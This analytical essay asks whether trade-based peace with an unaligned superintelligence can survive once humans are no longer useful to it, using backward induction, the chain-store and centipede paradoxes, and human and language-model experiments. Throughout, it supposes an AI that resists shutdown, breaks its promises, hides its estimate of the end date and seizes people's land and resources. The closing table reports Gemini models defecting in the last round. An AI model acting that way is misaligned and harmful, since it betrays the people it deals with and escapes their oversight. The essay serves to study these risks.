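# Can a bargain with a superintelligence last if humans will one day be useless to it?

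## The bargain and its foreseeable end

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Most of the work on living safely beside one concerns alignment, the problem of building AI whose goals agree with human goals. A smaller part concerns what would happen if alignment failed and the AI cared nothing for people. One answer is that people could trade with it. Whatever its goals, an AI needs electricity, chips, buildings and repairs, and for some time humans will run the power stations and factories that provide them. If people supply these things only to a partner that deals fairly, the AI does best by dealing fairly, much as a grocer who doesn't care about his customers still has reason not to cheat them.

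The problem with this answer is that the AI may one day be able to make everything humans now provide, using fewer resources, and both sides can foresee this. According to a well-known argument in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, cooperation with a known last day breaks down long before that day, perhaps at the start. There are several replies to this argument, most of which rely on some kind of uncertainty. Whether they help when one of the players is a superintelligence depends on what the bargain is and what exactly ends.

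### Trade without goodwill

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes a detailed case for peace through trade. It starts from present law, under which an AI system is the property of a company. The company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, because the system uses computing power for things the company does not want. The AI, if it can plan, has good reason to prevent this, since it cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off. Police, courts and governments would side with the company, so the AI would be in conflict with nearly everyone.

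They reduce the conflict to a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other. If both ignore, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The figures are arbitrary, and only their order matters. If the other player ignores, attacking brings 5,000 and ignoring brings 3,000. If the other player attacks, attacking brings 1,000 and ignoring brings nothing. Each side therefore attacks, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

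A contract not to fight would not help, because no court would remain to enforce it after a breach. Salib and Goldstein instead propose deals with less at stake. They argue that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Humans could then sell an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine, then more time for another, and a court could enforce each deal. In their model, each honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and trading continues until somebody attacks. Attacking a peaceful partner gives a payoff of 5,000, but 1,667 honest trades give each side a total of 5,001.

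Salib and Goldstein call these numbers schematic. The numbers leave out discounting, or valuing later gains less than present ones, which would raise the number of trades needed for peace to be worth more than attack. The arithmetic still shows that peace depends on how much trade is to come. If both sides knew that trade would stop after 1,000 rounds, peace would be worth 3,000 and a successful surprise attack 5,000, so the dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein note that their cooperative result appears only if the game has no predetermined number of rounds. They defend that assumption as plausible because they expect human work to keep its value for a long time.

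They also use the opposite assumption to argue against scholars who would give AIs only protective rights, such as a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI would expect humans to stop honoring such a right eventually, and that if the last round of a game will be a fight, the players have reason to fight from the beginning. A bargain with an AI that will outgrow its need for humans is open to the same objection, except that humans would have to worry that the AI will stop honoring it.

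Salib and Goldstein also restrict their argument by the strength of the AI. Humans can switch off a "low-power" system, while a "high-power" system could reliably overpower humanity and "may simply not need anything from humans". Their model covers the wide range in between, "moderate-power" systems of roughly human ability, for which war is a real gamble. They argue that this does not exclude superintelligence altogether because, by comparative advantage, an AI could far surpass human abilities and still gain by trading with people.

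### Comparative advantage and where it runs out

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why a party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with one that is worse at everything. Suppose that in one hour an AI running on a fixed stock of machines can either produce 100 units of the research it wants or service 10 server racks, while a human can either produce 1 unit or service 2 racks. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each rack it services, while a human gives up only half a unit. Both therefore gain if the AI pays the human any price between half a unit and 10 units per rack. At 2 units per rack, a human who services two racks in an hour earns 4 units of research instead of the 1 they could have produced alone. The AI saves twelve minutes, in which it can produce 20 units, so it gains 16 after paying the human.

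So an AI that is better than humans at every task can still have a use for them. Whether it does depends on its opportunity cost (what it gives up by doing a job itself), which can rise as the AI improves. If its research became ten times faster while its rack work stayed the same, doing each rack itself would mean giving up 100 units of research, and it would have more reason to hire people than before. Salib and Goldstein base their hope for a long peace largely on this effect.

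The example assumes that the stock of machines is fixed. If the AI can build more, it might give up 5 units of research for each extra machine-hour of rack work, including the materials and power. A machine-hour produces 10 racks, so the AI would give a human at most half a unit per rack. A human who makes two racks an hour would then earn 1 unit, exactly what they could have produced alone, and nobody would gain from the trade. If the AI gives up less research per machine-hour, the human's wage falls further. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) surveys economic models of full automation and reports the general result that wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work.

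A wage above zero may also be too low to live on. People need food, warmth and land, which have other uses. Suppose the AI could produce 3 units of research with the resources that keep one person alive for an hour of work. A worker could outbid the AI for those resources by earning 4 units an hour, but not by earning 1. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid jobs for most people may survive even when AI is better at everything. But according to Mohseni, he grants that if energy can be turned into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable.

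Another gap is that comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, when a strong enough AI could also take what it wants. With the first set of figures, the AI earns 16 units an hour by trading with a person and would gain only 3 by seizing what that person lives on, so it trades. Once it can build cheap machines for the racks, trading earns it nothing and seizing still earns it 3. Let T, the end date, be the last period in which humans can offer the AI something it values more than what it gives up by keeping the bargain. Here it gives up the 3 units it would gain by seizing people's land and power, so the end date arrives when its gain from human work drops below 3, while people can still do useful things.

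Human property could delay the end of the bargain for a while, since an AI might prefer buying land or machines to fighting over them and destroying some of what it wants. But Salib and Goldstein point out that this motive lasts only until the resources have changed hands. They also concede that if humans come to have nothing to offer, the rights they propose bring no safety and the AI's best course is again to seize what it can. They regard this as possible but not inevitable. When readers pressed them on it, they replied that there were no guarantees, though they expected mutually profitable trade to last substantially longer than most people assume. They may be right, but even a long delay does not remove the difficulty that a last day creates if both sides expect one.

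### Usefulness, leverage and contact

"The day humans become useless" can mean several things, and its meaning often shifts within arguments about AI and trade. Usefulness, in the sense used here, ends at T. Leverage is broader and covers whatever humans can withhold from the AI or do to it if it breaks the bargain. Mohseni traces this leverage to two sources, the AI's dependence on what humans supply and the costs humans can impose on it if bargaining fails.

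People's ability to harm the AI can outlast their usefulness to it. People who no longer do anything the AI wants might still be able to cut its power, or might have built what Salib and Goldstein call a "dead hand", a device that destroys things the AI values if it takes over. The reverse can also happen. An AI might have protected itself against every form of sabotage and still find it worthwhile to hire people to work on its server racks, in which case their only leverage is to stop work. Mohseni's model measures the AI's independence from humans on a scale from none to complete. In this model, the force of a threat depends on the damage relative to what the AI can produce, so a threat of fixed size counts for less as the AI's output grows.

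When two people play a repeated game in a laboratory, they collect their money and go home after the last round. Humans and a superintelligence would go on living on the same planet after T, and the AI could still take people's farmland or water. The textbook argument about last rounds still applies, because it requires only that the AI has nothing further to lose by breaking its word. That is the case once nothing humans do affects its gains.

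Continued contact also raises the stakes. A player cheated in the last round of an experiment loses only that round's value, but people cheated at T remain within the AI's reach indefinitely. The basic case is therefore one in which humans lose both their usefulness and their leverage at T but remain in contact with the AI. An arrangement that preserved some human leverage after T would be a different case.

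### One exchange, played once

The bargain is easier to analyse as a single exchange. Game theorists call an exchange that players repeat each period the stage game. Here humans move first, and either supply what the AI wants, such as a year's work in its power stations, or withhold it. If they supply it, the AI either keeps the bargain, by delivering the medicines it promised and leaving people's land alone, or breaks it.

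| Humans | AI | Payoff to humans | Payoff to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| withhold | has no choice to make | 0 | 0 |
| supply | keeps the bargain | 1 | 1 |
| supply | breaks the bargain | −L | B |

L is what humans lose when they supply and the AI cheats, and B is what the AI gets by cheating. In the running example, L = 1 and B = 2, so the AI gets one unit more by breaking the bargain than by keeping it.

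This game differs from Salib and Goldstein's in two respects. They let both sides attack, whereas here only the AI can betray the other, which puts the question of trust where it belongs when one side is about to outgrow the other. They also let courts punish a broken trade. A superintelligence that could ignore a judgment would gain from cheating even in a small trade, and the payoffs above reflect that. (Salib and Goldstein argue that law would still matter without reliable enforcement, as a focal point around which the parties could coordinate.)

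If the two sides play the game only once and humans have supplied, the AI gets 1 by honouring the bargain and 2 by breaking it, so it breaks it. Humans can work this out beforehand. They would lose 1 by supplying and nothing by withholding, so they withhold. Both sides get 0, although both could have had 1. Even a sincere promise from the AI doesn't change this, because the AI will already have the goods when the time comes to keep its promise.

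This outcome is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. In the running example, play stops as soon as humans withhold, so the AI never gets to choose. A Nash equilibrium would let the AI plan almost anything for that choice, provided that the plan deters humans from supplying. Subgame perfection instead requires the AI's plan to be what it would actually do, which is break the bargain. This requirement also rules out empty threats and empty promises on either side, so it is the right standard for asking whether a bargain can last.

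Let p be the probability that the AI keeps the bargain. Supplying then brings humans p × 1 − (1 − p) × L on average, and withholding brings them 0. The two are equal when p = L / (1 + L). This value is the critical belief, written p*, and humans do better to withhold when p is below it. With L = 1, p* is one half. If humans would lose 9 from a broken bargain and gain 1 from a kept one, they would need to be 90% sure the AI would keep it before supplying.

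*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models humans who can produce zinc and a superintelligence that can steal it, trade for it or ignore them. If humans first build up a surplus for trade, the AI steals it, because it gains more by stealing the surplus than by buying it. Humans foresee this and produce only enough for themselves. Trade still takes place if the AI pays in advance and is patient enough to wait for delivery, because humans then have no surplus to steal, and they deliver as promised. This works for zinc because the AI can hand over the whole price at the start. It works less well when humans want future conduct in return, such as thirty years of leaving their land alone, because the AI can't provide that in advance.

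Repetition offers a different remedy. Suppose the stage game recurs every year with no known end, and humans supply until the AI first breaks the bargain and never again after that. An AI that breaks the bargain gets 2 that year and nothing afterward, while one that keeps it gets 1 every year, so the AI will keep it unless it cares very little about the future. The humans' threat is credible because withholding is their best choice once they expect the AI to break the bargain every time. Cooperation is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but so is a world in which humans never supply and the AI would always cheat. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. Cooperation also requires that, at every date, the AI value its future gains from the bargain more than the extra gain from cheating now, and in year T it has no future gains to lose.

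Two questions follow: whether uncertainty can keep cooperation going until T, and what happens at T itself. The uncertainty may be about the AI's type, meaning its fixed preferences, which only the AI knows. A committed type keeps its bargains even when it would gain by breaking them, while an ordinary type keeps a bargain only as long as it benefits from doing so. Or both sides may know that T will come but not when. A good answer to the first question does not settle the second. An ordinary AI that benefits from being mistaken for a committed one will also keep its promises, so a record of kept promises may prove little. It can go on keeping them until the year when the mistake benefits it most.

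## Backward induction: how a known last day undoes the days before it

Suppose for the moment that nothing about the bargain is uncertain. Humans know they face an ordinary AI, the payoffs of the running example apply every year, and both sides know that humans will have something worth buying for exactly five years, so T = 5. If the bargain held for all five years, each side would get a total payoff of 5.

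Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, working out the last move first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. The AI makes the last move, in year 5. Humans have no year 6 in which to punish it for cheating, so year 5 is the same as the game played once. The AI would break the bargain, and humans foresee this and withhold.

In year 4 the AI gets 2 by breaking the bargain and 1 by keeping it. It would keep the bargain if it stood to lose enough in year 5 by breaking it, but humans will withhold in year 5 whatever it does. So it would break the bargain in year 4 too, and humans foresee this and withhold. The same reasoning applies to years 3, 2 and 1, so humans never supply anything and both sides end with 0. Economists call this unraveling.

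In the game without an end, humans kept the AI from cheating by threatening to stop supplying if it did. Here the threat doesn't work, because humans are going to stop anyway.

Both sides might seem to have given up too soon. Humans could let the AI cheat them once, in year 5, and still come out ahead, with 4 from the good years less 1 from the bad one. The AI would get 6. But humans who expect this would rather skip year 5 and keep all 4. Year 4 is then the last year with any supply, so the AI does better to break the bargain then, for a total of 5, than to keep it, for a total of 4. Humans who expect that would rather stop after year 3. The totals shrink as the process goes on:

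| Last year in which humans supply | Humans' total if the AI breaks the bargain that year | The AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

Each time one side decides to stop cooperating earlier, it gains one unit, given what it expects the other to do, but as both sides keep doing this, they lose everything they would have gained by cooperating.

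The length of the bargain doesn't change the result. With T = 1,000, the argument has more steps and each side forgoes 1,000 instead of 5. The sizes of L and B hardly matter either, provided that L is above 0 and B is above 1. An AI that stood to gain only a hundredth of a unit by cheating would still cheat in the last year, and the same reasoning would then rule out cooperation in every earlier year.

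### What the argument needs

The reasoning applies beyond the running example. If a stage game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium and the players repeat it a fixed, finite number of times, T, then the repeated game also has only one, in which they play the stage-game equilibrium in every period whatever has happened before. This requires that T, the payoffs and the players' rationality all be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without limit. Rationality here means only that each player chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff.

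To see why a second equilibrium would matter, suppose year 5 brought a joint project instead of the usual exchange. Each side gains 3 if both turn up, a side that turns up alone loses 1, and all other payoffs are 0. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so year 5 now has two equilibria. Humans can promise to turn up if the AI has kept its word until then, and to stay away otherwise. In year 4 the AI then gets 1 + 3 by keeping its word and 2 + 0 by breaking it, so it keeps the bargain. In the running example humans have no such reward to offer, because in the last year they withhold regardless of what the AI did before.

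A finite T gives the induction its starting point. Without a last year there is no move that the players can settle first.

Common knowledge is the most demanding condition. Humans withhold in year 5 because they know that the AI is rational. The AI breaks the bargain in year 4 because it knows that humans know this. Humans withhold in year 4 because they know that the AI knows that they know it. Each earlier year adds two more links, so the humans' decision in year 1 rests on a chain of nine links, and in a 100-year bargain it would rest on 199. The players also need the same chain of knowledge about the payoffs and T. If one link is missing, the induction stops there, and behavior in earlier years depends on what the players believe instead.

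### Selten's twenty towns

Many people who follow every step of this argument still cannot bring themselves to act on it, including Reinhard Selten, the economist who gave it its most famous form. In 1978 he described a chain store with branches in twenty towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the twenty competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Everyone sees each decision as it happens.

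A competitor who stays out gets 1, and the chain keeps a local monopoly worth 5. If the competitor enters and the chain shares the market, each gets 2. If the chain starts a price war, both get nothing. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) recounts the induction, which runs as it does in the bargain. In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it shares the market, and the twentieth competitor, knowing this, enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war would deter nobody, because the twentieth competitor will enter anyway. The chain therefore shares that market too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain ends with 40.

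A shopkeeper would probably fight the early competitors instead, to scare off the later ones. Each price war costs the chain the 2 it would have got by sharing the town, but each competitor it scares off is worth an extra 3. Suppose the chain fights the first seven competitors and the next nine stay out. Trockel points out that those nine towns alone bring in 45, which is more than the 40 the chain would get by sharing all twenty.

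Selten agreed. He wrote that he would follow the deterrence strategy in the chain store's place, and he had the impression that most people would too. In a passage quoted in Kaneko and Ishikawa's *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (2023), he reported that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

Selten did not think he had found a mistake in the logic. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one can suppose that players come to like cooperating, which changes the payoffs and removes the puzzle. That explanation fits badly when the tempting course is a string of price wars. Selten concluded that people make decisions at several levels of reasoning, and may see the rational solution at one level without acting on it.

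Like the chain, the AI can give something up now in the hope that its partners will later act on what they have seen. But the AI's reputation is harder to start. According to the induction, a competitor enters in every town, so the chain has repeated chances to show that it will fight. The AI can show good faith only if humans supply first, which the induction says they never do.

The bargain is also more fragile once a reputation exists. If every competitor believes the chain will fight, they all stay out and it never has to. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails the stricter test of subgame perfection because the chain would not want to fight if someone entered. Trockel builds on this with a version of the game in which the chain fixes its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered. A competitor can then fear a price war without doubting that the chain is rational,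 because it is unsure only which response the chain has chosen. Deterrence becomes an equilibrium by a standard about as strict as subgame perfection, which resolves the paradox.

The same device does not help the bargain. Cooperation there requires humans to supply, and each time they do, the AI must choose whether to keep its word. In the last year in which they supply, the AI gains by breaking it. The five-year bargain therefore has no Nash equilibrium in which humans ever supply, even if threats need not be credible.

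### Does rationality imply the induction?

If seven competitors in Selten's game trust the induction and enter, and the chain fights all seven, the eighth has to decide whether to still believe that the chain will share the market. For more than three decades economists and philosophers have disagreed about what a rational player should conclude after seeing a move that the induction rules out.

Much of the dispute concerns the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s. Two players take turns, and whoever has the move either ends the game or passes. In the hundred-move version that Kaneko and Ishikawa describe, each player gets 2 if the first player ends the game at once, and 202 if both players always pass. But the player with the final move gets 203 by ending the game there, so the other player would do better to end it one move earlier. The same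 reasoning applies to each earlier move, so by backward induction the first player ends the game immediately, and both get 2.

The strongest result in favour of the induction is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). It shows that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where they move in turn and see all earlier moves, then play reaches the outcome that backward induction predicts. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, later checked a proof of the theorem with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line. The conclusion therefore follows from the premise, and the disagreement is about whether the players' rationality is common knowledge.

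The economist Ken Binmore questioned the induction in 1987. Over the next two years, the economist Philip Reny, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, and the philosopher Philip Pettit with the economist Robert Sugden raised related objections. According to *Backward induction in games*, they held that its assumptions were implausible, if not incoherent. The social scientist Jon Elster explained the difficulty in a passage quoted in *A Case Study in Math (and Logic!) Abuse by a Social Scientist*. To work out what to do at the start, a player must imagine that the last round has arrived. Rational players would never get there, so the player must imagine that someone has been irrational, but the argument requires everyone to be rational.

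Suppose that, in the running example, humans supply in year 1 after all and the AI keeps its word. The AI has then given up a unit that, on the assumptions of the induction, it had no reason to give up, so in year 2 humans have evidence that at least one of those assumptions is false. The AI may not be rational in the required sense, its payoffs may differ from what they thought, or it may expect them to reward good behaviour. Pettit and Sugden held that players who have seen such a move are not entitled to keep assuming that everyone will be rational later. Without that assumption, humans cannot run the induction on years 2 to 5.

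The doubt also affects year 1. An AI that understands this may see that keeping its word once would undermine the humans' reasoning. If they then supply it one more time, it collects 1 and then 2, for a total of 3, instead of the 2 it would get by breaking the bargain at once. A perfectly rational AI could then have good reason to keep its word, even though the induction rules that out.

The defenders have several answers. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) reconstructs the argument without assuming that players believe they will be rational in later rounds. It assumes only that they do not believe they will be irrational. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that players need to know only that everyone will be rational at later moves, so a strange move in the past does not contradict the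 condition. The critics' case is strongest on whether it is sensible to trust someone's future rationality after watching them act irrationally.

Aumann's first theorem assumed that players would choose rationally even at points they know play will never reach. His critics attacked this assumption. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann calls their argument unsound, but he also shows how to avoid it in the centipede game by assuming only that players choose rationally at points that play does reach.

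The new proof also applies to the running example. Suppose that, when rationality is common knowledge from the start, year 3 is the latest year in which humans could supply. Then the AI knows in year 3 that no more supplies will come, so it breaks the bargain. Humans know that it will, so they withhold in year 3, which contradicts the supposition. Any other year leads to the same contradiction, so humans never supply. The proof doesn't depend on what anyone would think after a surprise.

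This makes the theorem hard to dispute on its own terms, but it also shows how much the theorem assumes. Aumann notes that knowledge here means absolute certainty, and that even a belief held with probability 1 is not enough. Players will not cooperate in a game that ends on a known date if they are certain from the start that everyone will be rational, and certain that the others are certain of it too. The theorem does not establish whether rational players would ever be in that position. The critics show that rational players need not keep to the induction once somebody has departed from it, a claim that Binmore regarded as generally accepted by the time he replied to Aumann. The critics do not show that the players would then cooperate, because losing one reason to expect betrayal does not give a player a reason to expect good faith.

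Part of the remaining disagreement is about what it means to say that a player would be rational if play reached a certain point. We can assume that everyone's expectations about later moves would stay the same, or that surprised players would revise them. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, finds that Aumann's theorem and an opposite result by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker are both true under suitable assumptions. The two results rest on different readings of the claim. Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, argues that the right reading depends on the context, which the formal models leave out. For example, if a chess master makes an odd move, it matters whether her hand slipped or she is setting a trap.

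Rosenthal proposed a more practical approach, in which players assign a probability to every later choice in the game, as they would to the weather, and reason backward from those probabilities. In year 4 of the running example, let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that humans will supply in year 5 if it keeps its word now. If it breaks its word, they will certainly withhold. Keeping the bargain gives the AI 1 now and, with probability q, 2 next year, for an average of 1 + 2q. Breaking it gives the AI 2, so it keeps the bargain in year 4 whenever q is above one half. Backward induction sets q at zero, but the logic of the calculation doesn't force a player to agree. David Kreps and Robert Wilson later worked out where such a probability could come from when humans are slightly unsure of the AI's type.

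### When it is obvious that the game is over

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a chapter in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies last-round reasoning to a superintelligence. It imagines a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will later spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. The chapter advises refusing, because the AI probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake, and once it is a superintelligence nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

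A footnote to the chapter discusses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a tournament lasts exactly ten rounds, a player does best to betray the other in the tenth, when no retaliation can follow. The footnote treats this as a quirk of the formal set-up, "easily fixed" by giving each match a random length. In ordinary life, people are rarely certain that they will never deal with each other again, and they build lasting reputations. But sometimes "it is pretty obvious that the game is over", because one side has become strong enough to betray the other with no realistic prospect of retaliation. The footnote's example is the European powers that broke their treaties with Native Americans.

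The footnote is right that this fix has limits. In a match of random length, a player deciding whether to cheat does not know whether another round will follow, and the fear that one will keeps the player honest. A superintelligence deciding whether to honour a bargain can check whether humans still supply anything it needs or could still hurt it. Uncertainty about the date when neither is true may keep it to the bargain until then, but offers humans no protection once it can tell that the date has come.

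However, the footnote supports a narrower conclusion than the induction does. It gives a reason to expect betrayal at the end, and for that the AI need only recognise the end when it arrives. Unraveling requires both sides to see the end coming, agree on when it will be, and know that the other sees it too. The young AI's deal also has no earlier rounds to unravel, because humans hand over everything they have to offer in a single exchange. In a bargain that runs for decades, the AI could have strong reasons to betray people at T and still have good reason to deal fairly with them until shortly before.

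How much of the unraveling to expect therefore depends on which of the induction's assumptions hold between humans and a superintelligence.

The problem assumes a finite T, and even the long run of trade that Salib and Goldstein expect would be finite. In the basic case, the last year also has only one equilibrium. If the AI gains even slightly more by breaking the bargain than by keeping it, and humans have no leverage after T, the AI will break it that year. This would change if an arrangement preserved some human leverage, or if the AI gained nothing by cheating.

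Common knowledge of T is much more doubtful. The date depends on how soon the AI can build cheap enough machines, which isn't fixed in advance. The AI would probably have the better estimate, and it would have reason to keep it secret. If humans think the end is forty years away and the AI knows it is ten, the AI can expect them to keep supplying, so it has no reason to break the bargain in year 1.

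The payoffs are not common knowledge either. Humans do not know how much a superintelligence would gain by cheating, or whether it cares about keeping its word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that people should not make the deal because they cannot tell an AI that would keep a commitment from one that is lying or mistaken about itself. In a single exchange, this ignorance does count against the bargain if humans think the AI is unlikely to be honest. In a repeated exchange, it also breaks the induction at its first step, which requires humans to be certain that the AI will cheat in the last year.

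The chapter adds that even a sincere young AI may be unable to bind the mature AI it becomes, which the chapter compares to a different person. If so, an AI may not know what its own payoffs will be in the last year, and the same system may be the committed type at one age and the ordinary type at another.

That leaves the assumption that both sides are rational. A superintelligence is more likely to meet it than any person, although its goals might be strange. People find it hard to follow long chains of reasoning about what others know, and in experiments they often cooperate until late in games with a known end. Humanity is also made up of thousands of firms and governments that will not act as one. A power company that sells electricity to the AI receives all of this year's payment, while the loss from a broken bargain would fall on everyone, so it may keep selling when humanity would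 do better to stop.

An AI that sees this has no reason to follow the induction either. If people will go on supplying, it does best to keep the bargain for as long as they do and break it at the last profitable moment.

So the induction probably fails as a forecast of what people and a superintelligence would do in the early years. Whether that is good for people depends on L. If they supply for five years and the AI breaks the bargain in the fifth, they end with 4 − L. With L = 1 they get 3, which is much better than the 0 they would get if the bargain unraveled. With L = 9 they get −5, and would have been better off following the induction and never supplying. People who must go on living within reach of the AI after T, with nothing left to bargain with, are probably closer to the second case.

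## How people and language models play when the end is known

Economists have tested backward induction on people for more than half a century, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, which two players repeat for a number of rounds that both know in advance. In many recent versions, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Unlike in the running example, either side can cheat, so the experiments bear on both parties to the bargain. They measure how long people keep trusting a partner when they know the end is coming, and whether they exploit a partner's trust when the end is near.

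### People unravel slowly

Reinhard Selten, who said he would not follow his own chain-store argument in practice, later ran one of the best-known of these experiments with Rolf Stoecker. In *End behavior in sequences of finite prisoner's dilemma supergames* (1986), 35 people each played 25 matches of ten rounds, with a different anonymous partner in every match. Once they had some experience, players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a match and then defected. As they played more matches, the first defection came earlier.

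Selten and Stoecker explained this with a model of learning. Each player starts a match with a round in mind for defecting. If the partner defects first, the player tends to plan an earlier defection for the next match. If the player defects first, they may decide to wait longer next time. People who learn this way take the same steps as backward induction, which cuts off one more round each time, but they take each step because a partner has just defected before they did. After 25 matches, players were still cooperating for most of the ten rounds.

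In James Andreoni and John Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), 14 people played 20 matches of ten rounds, keeping the same partner throughout each match. They cooperated much more than a group whose partners changed every round, so that nobody could reward or punish anyone. With practice, the people with fixed partners also began defecting later in the match. Another group had an even chance of facing a computer that cooperated in the first round and then copied its partner's previous move. This group cooperated the most, which suggests that people will cooperate with a partner who seems likely enough to cooperate in return.

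Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reconciled these findings in *Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018). They reanalysed earlier experiments and ran new sessions, with matches of four or eight rounds and payoffs that made cooperation more or less attractive. With experience, people learn to cooperate up to some round, as long as their partner does, and to defect from then on. Among pairs who start cooperating, the first defection comes earlier as they gain experience, whatever the payoffs. But experience can also change how many pairs start cooperating, so average cooperation can rise for a while even as the first defection comes earlier.

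The length of the match and the exact payoffs make no difference to the induction, but they had a large effect on how people began. Embrey and colleagues trace much of this to how confident players must be in a partner before cooperation is worth trying. The same calculation works for the running example. Suppose humans think the AI will either keep the bargain every year or break it in the first year, and let p be the probability that it keeps it. If they supply until it cheats, they can expect T × p − (1 − p) × L, so starting is worthwhile when p is above L / (L + T). For a single exchange, this threshold is the critical belief p*. With L = 1, the threshold falls to about 17% for a five-year bargain and 5% for a twenty-year one. With L = 9, it falls to about 64% and 31%.

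This makes a long bargain look safer than it is, because it leaves out the most common kind of partner in the experiments, one who cooperates for a while and then defects. But it explains why a person who has worked through the induction might still want to start.

### A month of daily play

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, which may be too short for cooperation to unravel completely. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2017), Andrew Mao, Lili Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play online on twenty consecutive weekdays, for up to 400 matches of ten rounds each. The first defection moved earlier for about a week, as in the shorter experiments, and then stopped moving. Roughly 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", who did not join in the unraveling even though this cost them a good deal. The researchers'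 model predicts that a large enough minority of such people can sustain cooperation permanently, even if everyone else is selfish.

A small calculation shows how a minority can do this. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 40% of players cooperate until a partner defects, while the other 60% defect from round 8 onward. A selfish player can defect first, in round 7, or cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in round 10 if the partner never has. Against one of the 60%, defecting in round 7 brings 3 points more than waiting. Against one of the 40%, it brings 6 points less, because the partner would have cooperated for three more rounds. Weighted by the size of each group, the gain is 1.8 points and the loss is 2.4, so it is better to wait. The selfish players have no reason to defect before round 8, and the unraveling stops.

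Results from the centipede game are similar. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had people play versions with four and six moves. The pile of money grew with every pass, and whoever ended the game took the larger share. The first player ended the game at once, as backward induction predicts, in only 37 of 662 games. Both players passed every time in 23 games, and the rest ended in between. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain much of this behavior by supposing that players thought there was a small chance of facing an altruist, who would always pass.

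People might behave like this because they do not look far ahead, or because some of them dislike betraying a partner. Limited foresight explains the creeping defection well, since people who could work out the backward induction would not need 25 matches to do so. It does not explain the resilient cooperators well, because people who still decline to defect first after several hundred matches have seen what happens in the last rounds and are probably not confused.

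The difference matters because a superintelligence would not share people's limits on foresight. It could work out in the first year what Selten and Stoecker's players learned from being cheated. It would behave like the resilient cooperators only if its training had given it something like their preferences, and the experiments on people provide no evidence about whether that would happen. Humans also could not count on 40% of their partners being trustworthy, as a player in Mao's experiment could after meeting many of them. They would face one AI, or several copies of one, so 40% would be their probability that all the copies are trustworthy.

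The experiments are a better guide to the human side of the bargain. Many people keep cooperating with a partner who has not yet cheated, even when both know which round is the last. That would make it worthwhile for an ordinary AI to wait until near the end to cheat, as the selfish players did.

### Language models that know the last round

Researchers have recently begun to give the same games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The broadest test, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), compared 25 models from seven developers. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds and the payoffs. It asked the model to choose between options labeled with neutral letters, such as J and F, and did not mention cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. The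 results pool the prisoner's dilemma with other games in which players gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to the ordinary type. It cooperated in more than 54% of cases in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also fell to zero in the last round. The text that the Gemini 3 models wrote while deciding often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then shifted to the language of defection in round 10.

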